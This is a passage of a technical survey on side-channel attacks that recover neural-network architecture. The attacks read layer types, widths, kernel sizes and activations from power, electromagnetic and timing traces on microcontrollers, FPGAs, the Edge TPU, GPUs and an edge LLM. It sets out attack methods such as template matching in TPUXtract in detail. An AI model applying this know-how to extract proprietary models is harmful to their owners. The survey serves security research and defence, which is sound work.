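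3. The attacker knows the inputs or the outputs, and they vary. Even a perfect measurement of a byte's Hamming weight gives only about 2.5 of its 8 bits of information on average, according to *Intermediate Rounds Analysis* (2020). In the toy example, knowing for certain that the first output contained seven 1s would leave eight possible key bytes. Repeating the same plaintext would never narrow these down, but a different plaintext rules out some of them.

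4. A nonlinear step separates close guesses. Suppose the attacker in the toy example had predicted p ⊕ k, the number that goes into the S-box, instead of the number that comes out. For those five plaintexts, the guess 2A predicts exactly one more 1 than 2B every time, so both guesses would have the same correlation with any set of readings. With a full range of plaintexts, a guess with one wrong bit would still get three quarters of the correct guess's correlation, by Brier and colleagues' formula. The S-box removes this similarity, because changing one bit of its input can change any number of bits in its output.

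5. There is one exact answer, and the attacker can check it. Encrypting a known plaintext with the recovered key and comparing the result with the chip's output takes a fraction of a second. The check also makes small errors easy to fix. If the traces narrow each of the 16 bytes down to two candidates, only 65,536 keys remain, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

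## How a layer's type and size appear in a trace

A neural network layer shows up in a trace much as a round of DES does, because the chip repeats a short sequence of operations many times. The layer's type determines which operations the chip repeats, and its size determines how many times.

Suppose a simple processor runs the digit-reading network one operation at a time. Its three layers then consist of very different loops.

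| Layer | What the processor repeats | Repetitions per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 multiplications, added up, then ReLU | 5,408 |
| Max pooling | Finding the largest of 4 numbers | 1,352 |
| Fully connected | 1,352 multiplications, added up | 10 |

In the trace, the convolutional layer appears as thousands of short bursts and the fully connected layer as ten long runs, one for each node. The length of each run depends on how many inputs the node has. If every multiplication took equally long, the convolutional layer would spend 3.6 times as long on multiplication as the fully connected layer.

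The convolutional layer also keeps reusing a few weights, while the fully connected layer keeps fetching new ones. Horváth and colleagues attribute the distinctive power patterns of different layer types to such differences in data access.

The pattern also depends on the software. *CMSIS-NN* (2018) describes a library of functions for running networks on Arm's small Cortex-M processors. For a convolution, the library copies patches of the image into columns, a few at a time to save memory, and then multiplies matrices. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, these functions ran 2.6 to 5.4 times as fast as simpler versions. The same layer on the same chip can therefore take several times longer with one library than with another. To turn a duration into a size, an attacker needs reference measurements from the same chip running the same software, which is one reason so many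 studies assume the attacker has a practice device.

### Layer type

The clearest evidence comes from microcontrollers, small and cheap processors that work mostly one step at a time. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recorded electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. Their attacker could feed the network known inputs but knew nothing about its structure. They knew of no earlier work that had used power or electromagnetic leakage to recover a network's structure.

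Most of the networks Batina and colleagues tested were multilayer perceptrons, which contain only fully connected layers. They considered these the worst case for an attacker, because every layer looks alike. Layers are easier to tell apart when a network has several types. For example, max pooling compares numbers, while average pooling adds them up and divides, so the two are easy to distinguish. Batina and colleagues also point out that an attacker could guess max pooling, since most convolutional networks use it.

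In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) measured power directly on an ATmega328P, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom chip based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Multiplications, additions and ReLU operations produced distinct peaks in the power trace. This supports the idea that an attacker can recognise a layer by its operations, but they didn't test whether an attacker could recover a network's whole structure. They assumed that the attacker had already found the number of layers and nodes by methods like those in *CSI NN*, and then recovered weights and inputs.

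Maji and colleagues also kept the chip's other circuits, such as its communication interfaces, inactive while the network ran. They argued that a real device would mostly use these circuits before and after the computation. That is plausible for their main example, a fitness tracker that collects a heart signal and then classifies it. A device that receives new data while still processing the old data would produce a messier trace.

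Joud, Moellic and colleagues (2023), in *Like an Open Book?*, asked how much of a network's structure someone could read from an electromagnetic trace alone. They ran multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on a Cortex-M7, a more powerful 32-bit microcontroller. They studied the CMSIS-NN library to learn what patterns to expect, and drew on general knowledge of how people design networks. Simple pattern recognition was then enough in all but a few difficult cases. They judged the attack relatively easy, unlike recovering weights.

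Horváth and colleagues list layer types and the number of layers as the main things this method recovers. They don't list known inputs as a requirement, which is consistent with the layers running in the same order whatever the input. But the method does depend on knowing the library, so an attacker facing unfamiliar software would first have to learn its patterns.

### Activation function

On a microcontroller, the time an activation function takes can be enough to identify it. Batina and colleagues tested four common functions. ReLU takes little more than a comparison with zero. Sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh to between −1 and 1. Softmax turns the outputs of the last layer into probabilities. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax all involve exponentials and division, which are slow in software and take different amounts of time for different inputs.

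The researchers timed each function on the ATmega328P in 2,000 traces with random inputs. The times below are in microseconds.

| Function | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

A single measurement is enough to recognise ReLU or softmax in this test. Sigmoid and tanh are harder to separate because their average times differ by only about 2%. A time of 100 microseconds would suggest tanh, but 180 microseconds could be either. Measurements over many inputs distinguish them, because tanh's times are more symmetrical between positive and negative inputs than sigmoid's. Horváth and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Takatoi and colleagues that distinguished the two by the shape of their power use instead of their duration.

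These timings don't carry over to other chips. On the Cortex-M3, sigmoid and tanh had similar minimum times, but tanh had the higher average, which reverses the result on the ATmega328P. The timings also wouldn't necessarily hold for another implementation on the same chip. With 8-bit numbers, a function of one input has only 256 possible inputs, so a chip can store all the outputs in a table. Looking up a sigmoid value can then take exactly as long as looking up a tanh value.

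Maji and colleagues found that even ReLU's duration depended on its input, with negative numbers taking more clock cycles than positive ones. This difference helped them recover weights, but it is too small for ReLU to be mistaken for a slower activation function. In the *CSI NN* timings, ReLU's duration varied by only about 3%.

An activation function can also visibly change the trace on more parallel hardware. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) reports that removing a single ReLU from a three-layer network changed the electromagnetic trace of a small graphics processor, whereas changing the weights barely affected it. Detecting an activation function is easier than identifying which one it is. According to Horváth and colleagues, published methods typically consider only the four functions in the table. They defend this because the four are widely used, but the list would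 not cover a network that used another function, such as ELU.

### Width

Batina and colleagues began with networks of one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output), each with five or six nodes. Every node appeared in the trace as a series of multiplications followed by a sigmoid, and the two operations looked so different that the researchers could count the nodes by eye.

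The same approach worked on a larger network, with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 nodes. Each node in the last hidden layer takes 20 inputs, one from every node in the layer before. A close-up of the trace shows 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, and this pattern occurs 50 times. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) likewise found that the nodes in a layer could be counted by eye in a power trace, even when the chip did the multiplications in a random order.

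Counting nodes doesn't show where one layer stops and the next begins. In a network with three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 nodes, the trace contains 16 similar patterns in a row. Batina and colleagues noticed small features at the boundaries, but could use them to identify the layers only with low confidence.

An attacker can use correlation power analysis to work out which layer a node belongs to, because all the nodes in a fully connected layer share the same inputs. Suppose the attacker has already worked out the first six nodes and wants to place the seventh. The chip multiplies the seventh node's weights by the network's inputs if the node is in the first hidden layer, or by the outputs of the first six nodes if it is in the second. The attacker knows the inputs and can calculate the outputs, so they can run the analysis on both assumptions and see which gives the higher correlation.

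The attacker therefore used SPA to find the nodes and correlation to group them into layers. The correlation tested a guess that was partly about structure, whereas an attack on a cipher would test only a guess about part of a key. Recovering the structure this way depends on recovering the weights, because the attacker can't calculate the outputs of the first six nodes without their weights, and a serious error in those weights would weaken the test for every later layer. The method also requires known inputs, which Joud and colleagues' method apparently does not.

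An attacker can also estimate a layer's width from its duration. On a simple processor, the time a fully connected layer takes is roughly proportional to its number of multiplications, which is its width times its number of inputs. In the larger network, the first and fourth hidden layers both have 50 nodes, but the first receives 50 inputs and does 2,500 multiplications, while the fourth receives 20 and does 1,000. The attacker therefore needs to know a layer's number of inputs to estimate its width from its duration. If they know the size of the network's input, they can estimate the width of the first layer, use that as the number of inputs to the second, and continue through the network.

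This estimate becomes less precise as layers get wider. Adding one node to a layer of 50 makes it 2% longer, but adding one to a layer of 200 makes it only 0.5% longer. Horváth and colleagues note that measurement noise and the need to align traces make it hard to detect a difference of one node.

Batina and colleagues checked their results by comparing the accuracy of each recovered network with that of the original. The network with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 nodes scored 60.9%, and its copy scored 60.87%. A network that read handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 nodes, scored 98.16%, and its copy scored 98.15%. Accuracy depends on both the weights and the structure. A copy with a missing layer would be very unlikely to match the original so closely, so these scores are good evidence that the method found the right structure for these networks.

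The evidence for convolutional networks is weaker. The team also copied a network with three convolutional layers, three pooling layers and one fully connected layer, and accuracy fell only from 78.47% to 78.11%. But they concentrated on the weights and didn't explain how an attacker would find the kernel sizes, the strides or the number of filters. The network was a published example from the paper that introduced CMSIS-NN. Horváth and colleagues don't list kernel size among the things this study recovered.

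### Kernel size

A larger kernel needs more multiplications at each position but fits into slightly fewer positions. Horváth and colleagues express this in two equations. For one filter sliding over one channel of an image (such as a grey-scale picture) with a stride of 1, the number of positions is:

C = (input width − kernel width + 1) × (input height − kernel height + 1)

The number of multiplications is:

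M = kernel width × kernel height × C

For one 3 × 3 filter in the digit reader, C is 26 × 26 = 676 and M is 9 × 676 = 6,084. The filter visits fewer positions with a larger stride, so the equation for C divides both brackets by the stride.

Duration and power use are related to the number of operations, so these two totals explain much of what a convolutional layer looks like in a trace. They don't always identify the kernel, however, because different kernels can have the same totals. Horváth and colleagues tested two pairs of kernels on an FPGA and compared their averaged electromagnetic traces. Applying their equations to the kernels gives these counts:

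| Input | Kernel (height × width) | Positions (C) | Multiplications (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 3 × 4 | 650 | 7,800 |
| 28 × 28 | 4 × 3 | 650 | 7,800 |
| 224 × 224 | 1 × 4 | 49,504 | 198,016 |
| 224 × 224 | 2 × 2 | 49,729 | 198,916 |

The researchers could tell the traces of the 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 kernels apart even though the two kernels have identical counts, so a trace must contain information about the kernel beyond the two totals. The difference may come from the order in which the chip fetches the pixels, since a 3 × 4 kernel covers three rows of four pixels and a 4 × 3 kernel covers four rows of three.

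The traces for the 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 kernels looked very similar. Both kernels have four weights, and their counts differ by less than half a percent. On close inspection, the researchers found a slight difference in timing, which they thought an attacker with reference traces for both kernels could use to tell them apart.

Every structure-recovery method in the survey assumed that kernels are square, and most of the studies considered only a small set of sizes, typically odd numbers from 1 to 11. Horváth and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, since almost all publicly deployed networks use square kernels. But an attacker who considers only square kernels could mistake a 1 × 4 kernel for a 2 × 2 one. The recovered structure would be wrong, and any later attempt to find the weights might fail too.

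The researchers conclude that attackers could reduce such mistakes by considering more kernel shapes. They show that this is possible for two pairs of kernels but don't give an error rate. A longer list of shapes also contains more kernels with nearly the same counts, so each comparison may depend on smaller differences, like the one between 1 × 4 and 2 × 2.

The number of filters is also ambiguous. The digit reader's first layer has eight 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1, which do 48,672 multiplications and produce 5,408 outputs. Thirty-two 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 2 would give the same totals, because each filter would fit into only 13 × 13 positions.

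The rest of the network can help distinguish these two designs. Each node in the last, fully connected layer does one multiplication for each number that pooling leaves. That is 1,352 multiplications with eight filters, but it would be 1,152 with 32 filters, because the same pooling would reduce each 13 × 13 map to 6 × 6. The layer with 32 filters also has four times as many weights to load.

Maia and colleagues used this kind of consistency in a 2021 study of graphics processors, which Horváth and colleagues describe. They first estimated each hyperparameter separately, then looked for the set of whole numbers closest to those estimates that could form a working network. In mathematical terms, they minimised:

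Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Here xᵢ* is the initial estimate of a hyperparameter and xᵢ is its final value. The final values must make each layer's output the right size for the next layer. Better estimates for a layer's neighbours can then correct a poor estimate for that layer.

Many studies narrow the possibilities further by assuming a stride of 1 or 2. Some assume that an image network has three input channels, for red, green and blue, or that all its convolutional layers use the same kernel size. These assumptions are often correct, but part of the recovered structure then comes from knowledge of common designs rather than from the trace. Results on standard networks may therefore overstate how well a method would work on unusual ones.

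### Why parallel hardware makes width harder to read

A layer of 128 nodes takes almost twice as long as a layer of 65 with the same inputs on a processor that computes one node at a time, but the two can take the same time on a parallel chip.

An idealised array that is 64 nodes wide can compute up to 64 nodes at once, so it needs one pass for a layer of up to 64 nodes and two for a layer of 65 to 128. The duration shows only how many passes the chip made, so an attacker who sees two passes can't tell where in that 65-to-128 range the layer's width falls. The digit reader's ten-node output layer would take as long as a layer of 64 nodes.

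The amount of power drawn may narrow the range. In the second pass, a layer of 65 nodes uses only one column of the array, while a layer of 128 uses all 64, so more of the circuit switches. But distinguishing 127 nodes from 128 would require detecting the activity of one column among 64. The nodes also no longer appear one after another, so they cannot be counted by eye.

Some microcontrollers have more limited parallelism. OpenMV's *CMSIS-NN*, a guide from a maker of small camera boards, explains that the Cortex-M7 can apply one arithmetic operation to several values in the same cycle. If a chip handled four values at a time, five multiplications would take as many steps as eight. This hides much less detail than a 64-wide array does, and Joud and colleagues could still recover network structures from a Cortex-M7.

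Memory can also weaken the link between duration and size. On a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory, the digit reader's fully connected layer could take longer than its convolutional layer despite doing fewer multiplications, because the multipliers would be idle much of the time while weights loaded. A long duration could therefore indicate either a large amount of arithmetic or a large number of weights.

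Horváth and colleagues report that an attacker often can't even count the layers by eye in traces from FPGAs and graphics processors. Of the 12 studies in their survey that tried to recover structure alone, eight used one of these two chips. Six of those eight relied on knowledge of common network designs to interpret the traces.

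## What has been recovered from edge accelerators

Recovering a network's structure can mean two things. In known-model identification, the attacker works out which network from a fixed list is running. In layer-by-layer recovery, the attacker works out the settings of each layer in turn, and may end up with a network that isn't on any list.

Which of these an attacker needs depends on the product. If the smart camera runs an unmodified MobileNet V2, which is a public design, an attacker who recognises it can look up every layer. But if the company designed its own network, or widened a few layers of a public one, that network isn't on the list, and the attacker can at best find the most similar one that is.

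### Identifying a known network

Timing alone can sometimes identify a network. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2023) describes how Won and colleagues timed networks from two public families, ResNet and VGG, on the Neural Compute Stick 2, an Intel accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They used the times to work out which network was running.

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues ran 15 popular convolutional networks, including EfficientNets and MobileNets, on a Jetson Nano and could tell them apart from its electromagnetic emissions. Picking one network out of 15 takes less than four bits of information. There are many ways to get those bits from a trace of a whole run, since the networks differ in total duration, number of layers and the pattern of each layer.

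Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026), lists among the defensive uses of side channels power fingerprints that identify a network remotely.

### Early attempts to read the layers

In the master's thesis *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, Treff (2021) tried to identify individual neural network layers from the power use and emissions of the Neural Compute Stick 2. The device ran a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and two fully connected layers. Most layers were visible as peaks in a single power trace. The last layer was so small that it barely showed, apart from making the run end later.

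Treff already knew the network and matched peaks to layers by adding one layer at a time and seeing which peaks appeared. An attacker would have to interpret the complete trace without that help. The size estimates were also rough. Treff concluded that the second convolution had a larger kernel than the first because its peak was larger. But a second convolutional layer usually has more input channels than the first, which could enlarge its peak even if the kernels were the same size.

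Intel's software converts fully connected layers into convolutional ones, so Treff couldn't distinguish the two. Treff treats this as harmless because both forms give the same result. However, the trace reflects the compiled network, which may differ from the one its designer specified.

Treff recovered almost the entire model, including the weights, by recording the data that the host sent over USB when it loaded a network. This was the thesis's most complete result, and it didn't come from power or emissions.

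Gupta and colleagues made the first substantial attempt to measure individual settings from power traces of an accelerator. They ran the smallest configuration of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, on an FPGA. This configuration can apply up to eight filters at once. Convolutional and fully connected layers drew much more power than pooling layers. The convolutional layers produced evenly spaced peaks, while the fully connected layers produced a finer, continuous pattern.

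Larger kernels made each peak wider and the layer take longer to run. Larger strides shortened the running time. Padding, which adds blank pixels around an image so that the output doesn't shrink, added peaks without changing their width.

An attacker can also use these traces to estimate a layer's width on parallel hardware. NVDLA processes up to eight filters at once, so a layer of 20 filters runs in three batches, of eight, eight and four. From the duration, an attacker can tell that there were three batches and therefore between 17 and 24 filters. Gupta and colleagues found that power use rose with the number of filters running at once, so the power drawn in the last batch can narrow the range further. They illustrated this with one, two, four and eight filters, but telling seven from eight would be harder.

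The researchers then trained neural networks to read four of the settings automatically, and tested them on LeNet, a small digit classifier. The networks identified the kernel size and the number of parallel filters correctly in all 100 test traces. They identified the size of the pooling window with 99% accuracy. They also distinguished max pooling from average pooling with 95% accuracy, which the researchers couldn't do by eye.

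These scores are high, but the ranges were narrow. The only candidate kernel sizes were 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the traces came from only the first convolutional and first pooling layers of LeNet. Gupta and colleagues expected the method to work directly on larger networks such as AlexNet, but they didn't test this, and later work on the Edge TPU suggests that deeper layers pose an additional problem.

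### FPGAs that share circuits between nodes

FPGA accelerators present a different difficulty because their designers can choose how much of a layer to compute at once. FINN, a framework for Xilinx FPGAs, builds separate hardware for each layer of a particular network. To save space, it can "fold" a layer so that several nodes share a circuit. A layer of 64 nodes folded fourfold has 16 circuits, each computing four nodes in succession. An unfolded layer of 16 nodes also has 16 circuits. The power drawn at a given moment may therefore depend more on the number of circuits than on the number of nodes.

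Meyers reports experiments on this, first published in 2022. The attacker controls part of an FPGA shared with someone else's network and uses sensors on the chip to track changes in its supply voltage. These power measurements don't require physical access.

A classifier trained on unfolded networks identified the width of unfolded layers every time. On folded layers, it was right only 48% of the time on the same board and 44% on another board of the same model. Training on a mixture of foldings raised accuracy on the second board to 79%. Meyers then identified the folding first and used a classifier made for that folding to find the width. Identification of the folding was 98% to 100% accurate on the second board. Identification of the width reached 100% accuracy for layers with fourfold folding.

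Using two boards makes this stronger evidence than using one, since no two chips are exactly alike. The folding classifier, trained on data from a board at room temperature, also kept at least 93% accuracy when the second board ran at temperatures from 0°C to 70°C. But the networks had only four possible layer widths (16, 20, 32 and 64 nodes), and the attacker already knew where each layer began and ended. The experiment shows that folding can hide a layer's width and that an attacker can still recover it, but not that an attacker could distinguish widths as close as 31 and 32 nodes.

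Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, studied the same framework. Their attacker already knows the network and wants to find out how the FPGA runs it, not to recover layers. They considered eight configurations, combining four degrees of folding with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. From one trace, they identified these settings with over 95% accuracy, and averaging four traces made the result almost perfect. Their conditions were noisier than Meyers's, because the accelerator was processing several images at once and an ordinary processor was active on the same chip. They argue that attackers need this information before they can recover weights, and that most earlier studies assumed attackers already had it.

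Other FPGA accelerators, such as the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU) from AMD-Xilinx, are ready-made blocks that can run many different networks. *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* (Sharma, 2025) presents SNATCH, an attack on the DPU that learns the electromagnetic patterns of layers on one device and uses them to interpret traces from another. Because SNATCH works with layers, it doesn't need a list of whole networks, and Sharma tested it on architectures absent from the training data. Sharma devised a set of reconstruction errors to score the results, so they are hard to compare directly with the percentages from other studies.

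### TPUXtract and the problem of depth

The most complete published result concerns Google's Edge TPU. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, tried to recover every setting of four types of layer. (In *No TPU Left Behind*, the same group assumed that the attacker already had the structure.) One of the four types was depthwise convolution, a cheaper form of convolution that applies a separate filter to each channel. They listed these possibilities:

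| Layer type | Settings considered | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 filter counts (powers of two from 8 to 2,048), 6 kernel sizes (2 × 2 to 7 × 7), 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 types of padding | 432 |
| Depthwise convolutional | 6 kernel sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 types of padding | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes, max or average, 2 strides, 2 types of padding | 48 |
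| Fully connected | 1 to 1,000 nodes, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

That makes 5,528 possible settings for each layer. Kurian and colleagues say that earlier side-channel studies considered a few hundred at most.

A layer's pattern depends on the size of its input as well as its own settings, and the earlier layers determine that size. An attacker therefore can't record 5,528 templates once and look for them anywhere in a trace. If the digit reader's first layer had 32 filters instead of eight, for example, the pooling layer would have to process 32 maps, even though its own settings hadn't changed. Kurian and colleagues recorded two networks that differed in this way, and the traces of their identical pooling layers looked very different.

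A stride of 2 in the first layer roughly halves the width and height of its output, so the layers after it also receive smaller inputs. An attacker who wanted to prepare templates for the second layer in advance would need one for every combination of first and second layers, or 5,528² ≈ 31 million. For the third layer, the number rises to about 169 billion. A classifier trained in advance would also need examples of all these combinations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the first layers of LeNet.

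TPUXtract makes its templates during the attack, one layer at a time. The attacker records a trace of each of the 5,528 possible first layers and finds the one that best matches the beginning of the target's trace. For the digit reader, this should be the convolution with eight 3 × 3 filters. The attacker then records traces of 5,528 two-layer networks that start with that convolution and differ only in their second layer. Because the first layer is correct, every candidate second layer receives input of the right size, so the one with the right settings should produce the same pattern as the target's second layer. The attacker repeats this for each remaining layer.

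The number of templates now grows in proportion to the network's depth instead of multiplying with each layer. Three layers need 3 × 5,528 = 16,584 templates. Kurian and colleagues needed about three hours per layer, so a three-layer network would take about nine hours. At the same rate, recording all 169 billion combinations would take more than 10,000 years.

TPUXtract keeps only the best match, whereas Chari and colleagues' attack on RC4 kept a short list of candidates at each step. Kurian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try alternatives if the match is poor.

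They measure the match with Pearson's correlation coefficient, as in CPA, but use it to compare the shapes of two traces, which makes the method closer to SPA. The templates can't include the target's weights because the attacker doesn't know them, so a good match must come mainly from the structure.

### What the 99.91% figure measures

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 networks that Coral offers for the Edge TPU. The networks had between 28 and 242 layers and were designed for tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects and estimating people's poses. Average accuracy was 99.91%.

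This average counts individual settings. MobileNet V2, for example, has 63 layers and 308 settings, so one mistake lowers its score by only about a third of a percentage point. The score also weights easy and difficult settings equally, and several settings have only two possible values. The method recovered 14 of the 18 networks (78%) without any error, which is a stricter measure.

The method got only one or two settings wrong in each of the other four networks. In MobileNet V2, it gave a count of 963 nodes for a fully connected layer that has 965. An attacker who built a copy with that structure would probably notice the error, since a classifier's last layer has one output for each category, and any attacker who can see the network's outputs could count them.

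The errors suggest that width is the hardest setting to recover. Three of the four networks with fully connected layers had errors, compared with one of the other 14. For fully connected layers, the method had to choose among 1,000 widths. The published list for convolutional layers has only nine, each twice the last, so it is much easier to tell 64 filters from 128 than 963 nodes from 965. Kurian and colleagues describe only the 965-node mistake in detail, so the other errors may have had different causes.

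Even so, an error of two nodes is small for a parallel chip. The idealised 64-wide array would need 16 passes for any layer width from 961 to 1,024 nodes, so the traces must contain more information about width than the number of passes does.

Kurian and colleagues also report that a mistake in one layer didn't cause mistakes in later ones. The 965-node error is weak evidence for this, because it occurred in MobileNet V2's fully connected layer, which comes at the end of the network. Their explanation of why depth matters implies that a large error in an early layer, such as reading 32 filters as eight, would give every later template the wrong input.

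### What the attacker needs

TPUXtract requires the attacker to run thousands of chosen networks on the same set-up as the target. This is easy on a development board like the one Kurian and colleagues used, but the owner of a finished product may not be able to load other networks onto it. The owner of the smart camera might then have to record the templates on a separate Edge TPU and hope that the two chips behave alike. Kurian and colleagues argue that their method could be adapted to other devices, but they don't report testing templates from one board on a trace from another. Meyers and Sharma did test their methods across devices, but on easier problems or with different measures of success.

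The attacker in TPUXtract can choose the inputs and knows what software runs the network, but doesn't need to see the outputs. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the chip works internally, which is a considerable advantage because Google hasn't published its design.

TPUXtract uses a list of layers rather than a list of whole networks, so it can recover a combination of layers that nobody has seen before. But if a layer's true settings aren't on the list, it can only return the nearest alternative. The published list excludes, for example, rectangular kernels and convolutional layers with 24 or 100 filters.

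That list also can't cover every layer in the networks Kurian and colleagues tested. MobileNet V2 and ResNet-50 use many 1 × 1 kernels, but the smallest kernel listed is 2 × 2. MobileNet V2 also has layers whose filter counts aren't powers of two. The researchers say that attackers can extend the method to any configuration, so they may have used a longer list in the tests, but they don't give one. The figure of 5,528 is therefore better read as the rough scale of the search than as an exact count of the alternatives the method ruled out in every test.

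Making templates takes up most of the three hours per layer, so doubling the number of settings on the list would nearly double the search time. Even at three hours per layer, the 28-layer network would take three and a half days and the 242-layer one about a month. An attacker could save time by trying common designs first, as Kurian and colleagues suggest, but this would help least with unusual networks, which are also the kind that an attacker can't identify from a list.

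The accuracy figure also leaves out the connections between layers. All but one of the 18 networks had branches that later rejoined, and Kurian and colleagues assumed the attacker would correctly guess which layers fed into each join.

TPUXtract used electromagnetic emissions recorded close to the chip, not measurements of its power supply. A power measurement of the whole board would also include the host processor and memory, and Kurian and colleagues didn't test whether such a measurement could distinguish 5,528 settings.

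### The results compared

The table separates the one study that identified whole networks from those that recovered layers or hardware settings.

| Study and device | Signal | What the attacker recovers | Range considered | Accuracy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*: Jetson Nano | Electromagnetic | Known model: which network is running | 15 networks | Networks distinguishable | The target is on the list |
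| Treff: Neural Compute Stick 2 | Power and electromagnetic | Layers: boundaries and rough sizes | No fixed list; read by eye | No score; one small network | The network was known and could run in parts |
| Gupta and colleagues: NVDLA on an FPGA | Power and timing | Layers: kernel size, parallel filters, pooling type and window | 3 kernel sizes; up to 8 parallel filters | 95–100% on LeNet's first layers | Practice traces of each setting |
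| Meyers: FINN on an FPGA | Power, from sensors on the chip | Layers: folding and fully connected width | 4 widths | Folding 98–100%; width up to 100% | Known layer boundaries; a practice board |
| Lomet and colleagues: FINN on an FPGA | Power, from sensors on the chip | Hardware: folding and number format | 8 configurations | Over 95% from one trace | The attacker knows the network |
| Sharma: AMD-Xilinx DPU | Electromagnetic | Layers: structure, one layer at a time | No list of whole networks | Scored by reconstruction error | A practice copy of the device |
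| Kurian and colleagues: Edge TPU | Electromagnetic | Layers: type and all listed settings | 5,528 settings per layer | 99.91% of settings; 14 of 18 whole networks | Chosen networks run on the same set-up |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the number of possible answers differs so much. Gupta and colleagues' 100% for kernel size came from choosing among three options, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. A random guess at a layer's complete settings from Kurian and colleagues' list would have a 1 in 5,528 chance of being right.

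The two most general methods, TPUXtract and SNATCH, both rely on electromagnetic traces. The results from power analysis are evidence that layers leave recognisable patterns in an accelerator's power consumption, but they cover only small networks or short lists of settings. Nobody appears to have recovered all the layers of a large, unknown network from an edge accelerator's power use alone.

### Independent evidence from the Edge TPU

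No other research group appears to have published a replication of TPUXtract's layer recovery. The closest independent evidence is *Leaking at the Edge*, a 2026 study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues also recorded the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions, but used them to reconstruct the images the chip was processing. Their method worked on several network architectures.

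Pankner and colleagues made their own measurements and found that the chip's emissions carry detailed information about its computation, which supports part of Kurian and colleagues' result. However, Pankner's team didn't try to determine the type or size of any layer, so their study can't confirm the 99.91% figure or show how much it depends on the original set-up. For a direct check, another team would need to test TPUXtract on a different board, preferably with networks that Coral doesn't publish.

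### Transformers

All the accelerator studies in the table used convolutional or fully connected networks rather than transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A typical transformer is a stack of nearly identical blocks. Each block combines information from different parts of the input, a step known as attention, and then passes the result through fully connected layers. TPUXtract's list doesn't include attention.

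This repetition should make it easier to count the blocks, and an experiment in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* supports this. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model small enough for local devices, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer. The electromagnetic trace for a single token (a word or part of a word) shows the model's 16 transformer layers one after another, between the step that looks up the input and the one that chooses the output.

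The researchers already knew this structure, which is public, and used the pattern to find the part of the trace that would reveal the output. Their attack recovered words and information about the user's prompt, not layer settings. The Raspberry Pi ran the model on its ordinary processor, without an accelerator. Alhalawani and colleagues therefore give good evidence that someone could count a transformer's layers on such a device, but not that they could find each layer's width, or that the layers would be as easy to see on a chip like the Edge TPU.

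Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recovered some transformer settings from the power use of larger graphics processors. They used the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's cards report to ordinary users, so an attacker needs only an account on a shared server. Power use rose in steps as a transformer generated its output, and models with more layers drew more power. In their tests, a classifier identified the number of layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) with 100% accuracy.

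But the custom language models in those tests had only nine combinations of layers and heads, so this is closer to identifying a known model than to working out each layer. The classifier also recognised the families of public models, with 95% accuracy for language models and about 91% for vision models. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran a small convolutional network on a consumer card, the card's power readings stayed almost flat and showed no distinct layers. The readings were too infrequent to follow individual operations, which may be why the method suits transformers, whose power use changes over a longer period.

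Two other projects from 2026 extended the electromagnetic work on graphics processors. *Kraken* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of how large language models leak their hyperparameters and weights. ModelSpy, by researchers from KAIST, the National University of Singapore and Zhejiang University, recovered layer configurations and settings from up to six metres away, even through walls, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). Most of the edge experiments assumed that the attacker could touch the device, which ModelSpy doesn't require. But a data-centre graphics processor can draw 200 times as much power as the Edge TPU, so ModelSpy's range on graphics processors doesn't show that anyone could recover layer structure from a 2-watt chip at a similar distance.

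## Recovering the order of operations and the connections between layers

A list of layers and their settings doesn't fully describe a network. An attacker also needs to know the order in which the layers run and which layers feed into which.

### Three kinds of call sequence

The order is sometimes called a call sequence, but that term can mean three different things. Suppose the designer of the digit reader adds a normalisation layer after the convolution. Normalisation rescales each filter's outputs to a standard range, which makes a network easier to train. The three sequences could then look like this on an Edge TPU:

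| Sequence | Contents |
|---|---|
| Layers the designer wrote | Convolution, normalisation, ReLU, max pooling, fully connected |
| Operations the compiler produced | Convolution with ReLU, max pooling, fully connected |
| Calls the host sends | One call for the whole network |

The last row depends heavily on the chip. Coral's compiler packs the supported part of a network into a single "custom op", so the host makes the same call for three layers as for 200. *Mercury* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) reports that on NVDLA, the host's driver schedules the layers and configures the accelerator for each one. On larger graphics processors, common software such as PyTorch starts a separate small program for each step of the network.

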